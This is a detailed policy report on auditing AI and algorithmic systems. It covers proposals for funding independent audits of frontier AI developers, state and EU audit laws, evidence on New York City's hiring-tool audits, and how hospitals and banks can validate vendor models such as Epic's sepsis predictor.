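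- Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory public scheme with a fee for each training run, based on the computing power used. If the fee depended on nothing else, careful and careless developers would pay the same.

All three raise the limit on compensation, but none removes it. Weil cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, which is more than any group of AI companies could pay.

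### A state institute

A public evaluator does not need fees from developers, and the law can give it a right of access. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wants the US government to test models and inspect every covered developer from the start. Under its proposal, accredited private verifiers might supplement this work later, but only the government could impose binding consequences.

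The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers and says that, with so few, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private market built from nothing. This weakens one argument for private verifiers, that a state agency could never keep up with a large industry.

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine industries. Governments tended to do more of the auditing themselves where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the information was sensitive and a few firms dominated, as in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation safety. The paper recommends that public bodies take part in safety-critical tests of AI, especially those that need access to a model's internals, and leave much of the rest to supervised private firms. It bases this on what governments have chosen to do, and did not measure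 which arrangements caught more faults.

Staffing is the obvious weakness of government evaluators. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of employees. In January, Brundage and colleagues reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had far less. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises one American proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so understaffing could let a bad model be released before CAISI had finished evaluating it.

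Government oversight replaces commercial pressure with political pressure. A government that wants its national companies to win may not welcome a bad audit result, and the White House currently prefers that the industry police itself, according to Curi. Although the OCC, a US bank regulator, needed nothing from JPMorgan, it still ignored the emails about the bank's risk model.

### A common fund that assigns auditors

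The proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment is *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). Developers would pay into a fund run by an independent nonprofit, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would choose assessors, pay them from the fund, rotate them after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year for companies that spend $19 billion to $100 billion. Five such companies would supply $50 million to $250 million a year, many times AVERI's budget.

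The plan relies on the industry to start the fund, and it is unclear what would happen if a company stopped paying. The company that spends the most would also contribute the most, and it could threaten to leave the fund after a harsh report, which Gujarat's factories could not do. A compulsory levy would solve most of this problem if developers also had to admit whichever assessor the fund sent.

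With that change, a common fund has better evidence for it than the other private schemes. But that evidence comes from factories, and a fund without back-checks might be much less effective. A fund would work well alongside a state institute, which could do the most sensitive tests and re-check some of the fund's reports.

### What the law requires in December 2026

No American state yet requires frontier developers to undergo an outside audit. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law makes developers describe their policy, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains, but it does not require an audit.

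New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes a similar duty. Legislators dropped the bill's original audit requirement after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Illinois passed the first American AI audit requirement in July, and it starts on 1 January 2028. Large developers will need a yearly audit of whether they have substantially complied with the act, so an auditor could truthfully report that a developer had followed a weak safety framework. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and publishes the report with redactions.

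The Illinois audits may never happen, because the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own audit requirements on frontier developers. Its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The Act would replace the Illinois audit with a yearly federal one on much the same terms, and would require licensed verifiers only for the very largest developers.

The European Union goes further by committing signatories of its code of practice for general-purpose AI to independent external evaluations, including after a model is on sale, as Brundage and colleagues explain. Signing is voluntary, but signatories are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January. The duty applies only as far as a signatory can find qualified evaluators, so a shortage can excuse a developer from outside evaluation.

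Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself. It can restrict a model's sale and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to an August report in The Next Web. A developer cannot avoid such an evaluation by choosing a more lenient auditor, but the Commission needs enough skilled staff to carry it out.

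### Too few experts for strict rules

Every scheme draws on the same small pool of people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and public institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. Many experts own shares in the companies they would examine, and former employees of private companies often cannot sell theirs quickly. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois rules to shrink the pool further. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

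The wording of a conflict-of-interest rule affects who can serve as an auditor. Suppose there are 300 qualified people, and 100 of them each own shares in one of five frontier developers, with 20 shareholders per developer. A rule against owning shares in the company under audit excludes 20 people from each audit, while a rule against owning shares in any frontier developer excludes all 100 from every audit. The narrower rule keeps more experts but lets someone who owns shares in one developer audit its rival, and that person could profit from being too harsh.

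Similar trade-offs arise when people move between developers and auditors. A long wait between working for a developer and auditing it would exclude people with the most recent knowledge. With no wait, auditors may go easy on former colleagues or on a company they hope to join. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task while someone else leads the audit. They admit that the lead could become a front for the subcontractor, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings.

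Disclosure alone is a weak substitute for independence. A reader who learns that an auditor owns shares in the developer still has to decide whether to believe the report, and may have no other report to read. A workable compromise would bar anyone with a stake in the developer or its rivals from writing the conclusions, but let people with disclosed stakes run tests that a colleague without one can repeat. This exemption should expire, because auditors who benefit from a shortage of experts have little reason to train their competitors.

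## What legally required algorithm audits have produced

New York City law requires independent audits of software that screens job applicants, and European Union law requires them for the largest online platforms. Under both laws, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, so the results are some guide to what a similar rule for frontier AI developers might produce.

### What New York's auditors calculate

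New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening applicants with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The law took effect in July 2023, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it.

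The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If a tool selects which applicants advance, each group's selection rate is the number selected divided by the number who applied. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 60 men and 51 women. The selection rates are 60 and 51 per cent, and the women's impact ratio is 0.51 / 0.60, or 0.85.

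Federal employment regulators generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In one of the city's illustrations, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, though there are only 12 of them. Local Law 144 would allow the employer to publish that figure and keep using the tool, though the employer might still face a lawsuit under other laws.

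If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss disparities in who gets interviewed. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio between the two groups' shares is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, women get interviews at a third of the men's rate.

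### Who counts as independent, and which tools count

An auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, it must not have an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The definition does not mention audit fees, the prospect of a contract the following year, or consulting work for the same client.

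*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), which drew on interviews with 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024, found that auditors filled these gaps in different ways. Several had audited companies they already worked with. Some thought an auditor should never advise a client on fixing a tool, while others sold that advice, and two found it more lucrative than auditing. Some employers did early audits in-house, arguing that another of their departments was independent. That argument is hard to reconcile with the city's final rules.

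The employer also decides whether the law applies. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that gives a tool's score 60 per cent of the weight and an interview 40 per cent therefore needs an audit, but one that uses the same tool with the weights reversed does not, unless it lets the score overrule the interview. Applicants cannot see the weights and have no formal way to challenge the employer's decision.

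Interviewees who knew how the law came about said software vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow this definition. Civil society groups had warned the city that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt.

### A search of 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright, Muenster and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for the audits as a job applicant would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to half an hour on each employer's website and its profiles on job sites. The search and follow-up emails turned up audit reports from 18 of 391 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Only 11 employers had both.

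Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit. The share among all employers may be lower, because the researchers had included some employers after finding their audits in an earlier search. The rest of the list was mostly employers of recent Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the other 95 per cent of employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

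In 13 distinct audit reports that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, break that rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Not publishing an audit can be a sensible choice for an employer. The highest fine for an unaudited tool is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year if the city counts one violation a day. A published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs much more. Wright and colleagues say their data cannot prove that employers are withholding bad results, but they did find one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply when they asked about the removal.

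A larger collection of audits gave less favourable results for the tools. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two studies are compatible, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53 per cent. But the figure shows that some employers will publish unfavourable results.

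### Missing and invented data

A bigger problem is that the ratios may be wrong. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Under the rules, auditors must leave these applicants out of the calculation and report how many there were.

In the example above, suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 51 out of 120, and their impact ratio would drop from 0.85 to 0.71. If all 20 were women it advanced, the ratio would be 0.99. The published 0.85 is therefore consistent with either a violation of the four-fifths rule or nearly equal selection rates.

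Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, in the audits that disclosed enough information, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. They consider this case unlikely because it assigns every applicant whose group is unknown to a single group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28 per cent, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty in audits meant to tell applicants whether a tool is fair.

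Some of the data were not real. Employers without enough records may use "test data", and 16 per cent of the reports did. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will be about the same for men and women however the tool scores real applicants, so such an audit was very unlikely to find bias. In another report, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

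The law puts the duty on employers, but vendors often hold the data. According to the interviews, some vendors refused to share it or cited non-disclosure agreements. Auditors described inferring applicants' race and sex from their names, which the rules do not allow. One client had no data on sex and assumed a 50/50 split because that is roughly the national figure. One auditor said it would be easy to pick rows from a client's data that gave "stellar results", but denied ever doing so.

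Employers that use the same tool may pool their records for an audit, and a first-time user can rely entirely on other companies' results. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in reports posted by different employers, and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Because employers set their own cut-off scores, a tool that treats groups equally at one company may not do so at another. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. In the 2024 study, this removed a fifth of the impact ratios, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

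The city's rules specify the calculations but, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

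### How the city enforced the law

The New York State comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department responsible, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

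The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies posted the results. These were only potential violations, but a few borderline cases would not explain so large a difference. The department had not used its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

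It had also taken the 32 names from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain. Those lists contained companies that had published an audit, so the exercise could not catch a company that had published nothing. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells Local Law 144 audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

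The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because most test complaints were misdirected. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. It would not commit to finding out why complaints were so rare, looking for violators without waiting for a complaint, or fully investigating the 17 potential violations.

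Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The comptroller concluded that the department could do so but rarely did. The department now has more money and staff, and in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects it to enforce laws more aggressively under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. That could include the hiring law, but the department has many other laws to enforce.

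### The EU's audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act is written to avoid some of these weaknesses. The European Commission designates the platforms and search engines that must be audited, so a company cannot exempt itself by changing how it describes an algorithm. The companies pay for the audits but must give auditors access to relevant data and premises. The fee must not depend on the result, and the auditor must not have sold the company related non-audit services in the year before the audit.

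Each year the auditor must also assess, with "a reasonable level of assurance", whether the company has met its obligations under the Act, as *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains. In auditing, reasonable assurance means high but not absolute confidence. The Act, as quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), requires the opinion to be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific fixes and a timetable.

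Large accounting firms did much of the auditing in the first round, in 2024. EY audited Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) also cites EY's audit reports on Google Search and Pinterest. These firms had long experience with formal audits, unlike many of the people who audited hiring tools in New York.

Legally required algorithm audits have adopted financial auditors' way of thinking about risk. Under the draft EU rules described in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), auditors were to consider inherent risk, control risk and detection risk. These are the chances that a breach occurs, that the company's controls miss it, and that the auditor misses it too. If they are 20, 50 and 30 per cent, the chance of an undetected breach is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 3 per cent. If the controls actually miss 90 per cent of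 breaches, the figure is 5.4 per cent. An auditor who accepts a platform's flattering account of its controls will therefore underestimate the risk of an undetected breach.

Platforms must offer users a version of their recommendations that does not rely on profiling them, and an auditor can check whether this option exists and works. Platforms must also reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public debate. An auditor has to judge whether a platform has done enough, so a positive opinion on this duty is weaker evidence of compliance.

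The Commission's own investigations could be used to check auditors' opinions, if both cover the same duty and period. If the Commission found a breach where an auditor had given a positive opinion, readers would have reason to doubt that auditor's other opinions. If the auditor had already reported the breach and the platform had not fixed it, the problem would be the auditor's lack of influence over the platform. Without such comparisons, Article 37's better design is not evidence that its audits are rigorous.

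### Scope, standards and enforcement

The narrow scope of New York's audit law can explain why so few audits exist, but not why the published ones are poor. Nobody knows how many audits the narrow scope has prevented, because there is no count of the tools the law should cover.

Weak standards are easiest to see in the published audits. Gerchick and colleagues attributed only a small part of the problems they found to employers or auditors breaking the rules. Even under full enforcement, an audit could leave out hundreds of applicants whose race was unknown, as long as it reported how many.

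Poor enforcement explains the violations the city missed, and probably some of the unpublished reports. It may also explain why Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some employers may have stopped using their tools. Better enforcement alone would produce more audits, but many would be as uninformative as the existing ones.

The effect of letting employers choose and pay their auditors is harder to isolate, because New York has no comparison group like the one in the Gujarat experiment. A New York employer may not even need a lenient auditor, since it can commission an honest report and withhold it. A factory in Gujarat could not withhold a report, because its auditor sent the results to the regulator. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a public repository run by the enforcement agency. That would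 make missing reports easier to spot, but the agency would also need to know which employers had commissioned audits.

### The case for imperfect first audits

One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared the law to a first pancake, which is "always pretty awful in the pan" but makes the next ones better. The audits had some benefits, such as revealing how many companies had never recorded the data needed to check their tools for bias. Some clients who had been "frugal" with their data handed it all over once the first results showed a problem. Another auditor said the process had given clients a single document describing their system, which let other staff join the discussion.

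Wright and colleagues criticise the law but also defend it. They think it is most likely to do good by making employers pause, measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. That removes the software's bias, but applicants may be no better off if the human reviewers are more biased, and the law does not require anyone to measure the reviewers' bias.

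Even poor audits, once published, also gave outsiders something to check. Without them, Gerchick and colleagues could not have discovered the random scores, and the comptroller could not have shown how much the city had missed. This is a weaker defence of the audits if later rounds repeat the first. Almost all the 2024 reports that could be matched with one from 2023 used the same auditor and type of data, and some appeared to cover the same period as the earlier report.

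## Testing a bought model without its code or training data

Employers in New York City who want an audit of their hiring software often depend on whatever data the vendor will share. A bank or hospital that buys a predictive model is usually better placed to test it. It may never see the code or the training data, but it can compare the model's predictions with what happened to its own borrowers or patients.

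In the United States, the Federal Reserve and OCC encourage banks to validate the models they buy, even when the vendor withholds its code, data or methods. Their 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, applies the same principles to vendor products, including bought data and parameter values, as to models a bank built itself. The bank should validate the product, using its own staff or outsiders, and learn what it can about the design, development data and past performance. It should then monitor the model and compare its outputs with outcomes. If the bank has customised the model, validation should cover those changes too. The section on vendor products is no more enforceable than the rest of SR 26-2, and the agencies give no advice on what to do when a vendor refuses to answer questions.

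### Epic's sepsis model at one hospital

A model that predicts sepsis shows what a buyer can find out without the code. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs stop working properly, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a level the hospital chooses. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

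Epic developed and validated its sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital, an Epic customer, then checked the model against 38,455 of the hospital's admissions from 2018 and 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found that the model performed "substantially worse" than Epic had reported.

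The Michigan researchers measured the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

The AUC does not tell a ward how many alerts to expect. For that, a buyer needs the prevalence of sepsis, the model's sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases it flags) and the alert rate. At Michigan these were 6.6, 33 and 18.1 per cent. Out of every 1,000 admissions:

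- 66 patients developed sepsis;
- the model flagged 22 of them and missed 44;
- it raised alerts on 181 patients, so 159 of the alerts were false.

Doctors had already begun treating many of the 22. For every 1,000 admissions, the model flagged only about five patients who had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time.

Much of the gap between the two AUCs comes from how sepsis was defined. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. A model can do well by that standard if it raises the alarm just as a doctor orders antibiotics, when the doctor no longer needs it. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that was not clinically meaningful, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate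 than claimed*.

Epic disputed the study. It told Jercich that the researchers had set the alert level too low for ordinary doctors and nurses and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

The complaint about the alert level is weak. The researchers used a score of 6, which is within the 5 to 8 range that Epic recommended. A higher level would have reduced the false alerts but missed more than 44 cases. It could not have changed the AUC, which is calculated across all levels. The 183 patients are a better argument for the model, since a single early diagnosis can save a life. But the hospital would have had to handle 6,971 alerts to find them, or 38 for each patient.

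A model's accuracy also does not show whether its alerts speed up treatment. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic's director of nursing informatics cited a favourable study by MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. Research elsewhere found that patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner with the model.

### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can tune on their own patients' records. Epic's own tests gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, so this time the results supported the vendor's figures. The old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation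 of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 at Tufts Medicine in Boston without local tuning.

The table converts the published rates into approximate counts per 1,000 patient visits.

| Version and place | Sepsis cases | Flagged | Missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan | 66 | 22 | 44 | 159 |
| Version 2, Michigan | 41 | 25 | 16 | 163 |
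| Version 2, Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 38 | 26 | 110 |
| Version 2, Emory (Atlanta) | 35 | 21 | 14 | 60 |
| Version 2, MetroHealth | 18 | 11 | 7 | 40 |
| Version 2, Tufts | 33 | 20 | 13 | 120 |

The studies defined sepsis differently and had different patients, so the rows do not rank the hospitals. Wong and colleagues also chose each system's alert level afterwards so that the model would catch 60 per cent of cases. They left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises ignoring scores from that period. This exclusion removed about 18 of every 59 sepsis cases at Michigan, so the new model flagged 25 of every 59, or 42 per cent.

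In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version, four years after the Michigan study.

### Settling the use and questioning the vendor

Before testing a model, a buyer should write down what it wants the model for and which failure would do the most harm. A hospital might want to alert nurses to patients with sepsis whom no doctor has begun to treat. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) showed that a sepsis model's measured performance depends heavily on whether the test includes predictions made after treatment began.

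Researchers tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 77,582 Michigan admissions. When they counted every score up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores recorded after a doctor had ordered a relevant test or treatment, it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The model used antibiotics as an input, so it had probably been picking up doctors' suspicions of sepsis.

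Agreeing on a narrow purpose takes clinicians' time, and the hospital will need further tests before it uses the model for anything else. Copying a phrase such as "supports clinical decisions" from the vendor's brochure is easier, but that phrase is too vague for any test result to contradict.

The buyer should then ask the vendor which customers and years the training data came from, how the vendor defined the outcome, which inputs the model uses and where the model has performed badly. Even a buyer with excellent records needs to know the training period. If a vendor built a credit score on loans from 2015 to 2022, perhaps including the buyer's own, a good result on those loans is little evidence that the score will work on new ones.

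The buyer should record each question the vendor refuses to answer and decide whether to accept the gap, restrict the model's use or buy something else. Persistent questions can delay a purchase, and a vendor may answer only under a confidentiality agreement that stops the buyer from publishing its results.

A busy buyer may file the vendor's validation report as its own. A hospital that did this with Epic's first sepsis model would have had honest figures based on a definition of sepsis it might not have chosen. The buyer's report should state who produced each result and include at least one result from the buyer's own data.

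### Testing with inputs and outputs alone

A buyer can test the model on its own data by running it on old records or by letting it score new cases silently, without showing the scores to staff. Testing on old records takes days, but the records may contain information entered after the moment of prediction, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. A silent trial, such as the one Tufts ran, takes months and uses the data as they arrive. The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues could not test both versions silently because their staff already relied on the alerts, so a hospital should run its silent trial before anyone depends on the model.

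Even a local test can hide poor performance, depending on the measure it uses. Tuttle and colleagues got their AUC of 0.86 by using only each patient's highest score in a certain period. When they assessed the predictions hour by hour, as staff would experience them, the AUC fell to 0.62. There were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six by the first method. A hospital can count patients if it wants to draw up a watchlist, but it should count alerts if each one will interrupt a nurse.

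A bought model should do better than a simple alternative the buyer could get cheaply. Kamran and colleagues built a basic model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. For predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, its AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.62 for the first version of Epic's sepsis model. For predictions made before treatment began, the basic model did better, with an AUC of 0.51 compared with 0.47.

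The Federal Reserve and OCC suggest benchmarking, which compares a model with an alternative, as a practical option when the model's theory is hard to assess directly, as is often the case with vendor models. The comparison requires an analyst, whom a small buyer may not have, though an existing rule or checklist can serve as the alternative. Benchmarking achieves little if the alternative is weak. The second version of Epic's sepsis model beat the first at all four health systems, but the first was a weak comparator. The second version's AUCs were generally lower than those reported for some other advanced sepsis models, such as COMPOSER and SepsisWatch.

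**Changed inputs.** The validator can change one input at a time and see how the output moves. If a loan applicant's income rises by a dollar, the credit score should not drop by 40 points. Missing values deserve particular attention, as Epic's advice about the first hour shows. The validator can also enter a temperature in the wrong unit or duplicate a laboratory result. Some models, including Epic's second version, use decision trees, whose outputs change in steps, so a jump in the score is not always an error.

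These tests need a separate copy of the system, since nobody should put invented patients into live hospital records. They also need someone who knows which mistakes staff make. A validator who varies only inputs that barely affect the model will overestimate its stability.

**Thresholds.** Before running any of these tests, the buyer should write down what result would make it reject the model. Suppose a hospital wants to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases and will accept at most five false alerts for each true one. Epic's second version would pass at Emory, MetroHealth and the Oregon hospital but fail at Michigan, where there were nearly seven false alerts for each true one. A stricter hospital might require about 60 per cent of alerts to be true, as earlier research cited by Kamran and colleagues suggests, and would then reject both versions at every hospital in the table.

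A threshold set in advance may rule out a model that would have been worth having, so there should be a way to change it. But any change should require written reasons and approval from someone who did not choose the model. Otherwise the buyer can look at the results first and then adjust its requirements to match what the model can do.

The buyer also has to choose its own alert level. To catch 60 per cent of cases, Michigan needed to alert at a score of 14 and Emory at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients.

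### Limiting the use, monitoring and re-testing

A model that fails for one purpose may be good enough for another. In the study by Wong and colleagues, staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours, but only four to eight to find one who did so at any point in the stay. A hospital could therefore use the score to put patients on a watchlist rather than to call a doctor at once, though it would lose some of the benefit of an early warning. This restriction has no effect in practice if it appears only in the policy manual and the software still sends the alert to everyone.

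Many hospitals mute further alerts for a while after each one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hourly AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm could mute a later true one. A buyer should therefore test the model with the settings the hospital will use.

Sometimes a buyer needs to use a model before testing is complete. The Federal Reserve and OCC say that banks generally validate a model before first using it, but allow exceptions for reasons such as an urgent business need. When a bank makes an exception, it should explain the model's limitations to the people involved, and may restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely. The exception should have an end date, or the bank may never finish the validation.

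Once the model is in use, someone should regularly count the alerts, the cases caught and the cases missed. This does little good unless someone has to act when the numbers get worse. The counts are harder to interpret because alerts change treatment. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the standard definition of sepsis depends partly on such orders, so an alert can look correct because of the orders it prompted. Wong and colleagues acknowledged this risk but found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the new version arrived. Early treatment can also prevent a case and make a good alert look false. A hospital can have doctors review a sample of charts, which is expensive but less misleading.

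After each vendor update, the buyer should run the old and new versions on the same recent cases and examine the cases where they disagree. It should do the same after tuning the model on its own records, using cases it kept out of the tuning. During testing, the buyer may have to stay on an older version that the vendor no longer supports, so it may have to install an urgent security fix before testing it. Filing the vendor's release notes does not replace a re-test, because a change that the vendor considers minor may matter a great deal to one customer.

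### How many hospitals test their models

In 2024, 71 per cent of American hospitals used predictive AI in their health record systems, and 80 per cent of those used models from the company that supplied the system. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71 per cent of the hospitals using predictive AI had tested all or most of their models for accuracy on local data, up from 63 per cent a year earlier. The share that had tested for bias rose from 44 to 57 per cent. About 58 per cent had evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after introducing them. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025), which used the same survey, found that 47 per cent of hospitals with predictive models did all three kinds of check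 for most models, and 33 per cent did none.

These figures probably make hospitals look better than they are. Only about half of the hospitals responded, and a senior member of the IT staff usually filled in the form. The survey did not separate bought models from those that hospitals built themselves, and it had no question about whether any model had failed. A hospital could also count a test done by its parent health system, although the same model can perform differently at two hospitals in one system. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes such variation across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters.

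Independent hospitals did the least testing. Only 41 per cent of those using predictive AI had tested most of their models for accuracy, compared with 76 per cent of hospitals in larger systems, and the gap had widened since 2023. Government-owned hospitals and small, remote ones also tested less than others.

Some of these hospitals lack data as well as staff. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year might see 30 cases of sepsis. If the model flags 18 of them, its measured sensitivity is 60 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be from 42 to 75 per cent. Ten similar hospitals that pooled their records would have 300 cases and could narrow the range to about 54 to 65 per cent. The pooled figure might still be wrong for any one of them, so each should also check its own results for obvious failures.

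Small banks have a similar problem. In 2025, the OCC told community banks that its guidance did not require annual model validation. Validating less often saves these banks money but does not improve the models.

Hospitals are meanwhile buying tools that are harder to test. By 2025, 77 per cent of US hospitals used generative AI, most often to draft notes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Of those, 85 per cent used at least one tool from a company other than their record vendor. A drafted note has no later outcome to compare it with, but a hospital can have clinicians check a sample against the recordings and count errors such as an invented allergy separately from clumsy wording.

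### Contract terms that make testing possible

A buyer has the most bargaining power before it signs, so it should secure the means to test the model in the contract:

- **Notice of changes.** The vendor says what will change in the model, its inputs or its default settings, and when, early enough for the buyer to re-test. Without notice, a buyer may mistake an update for a change in its patients.
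- **Test access.** The buyer gets a separate copy for invented and historical cases, may run old and new versions side by side, and can keep the outputs. It may also bring in an outside validator.
- **Disclosure.** The vendor states the training period, the definition of the outcome, the inputs and the known weaknesses.
- **Freedom to publish.** The vendor may comment on a draft within a fixed period but cannot veto it. Other customers can then learn from the test, as they could from Michigan's.
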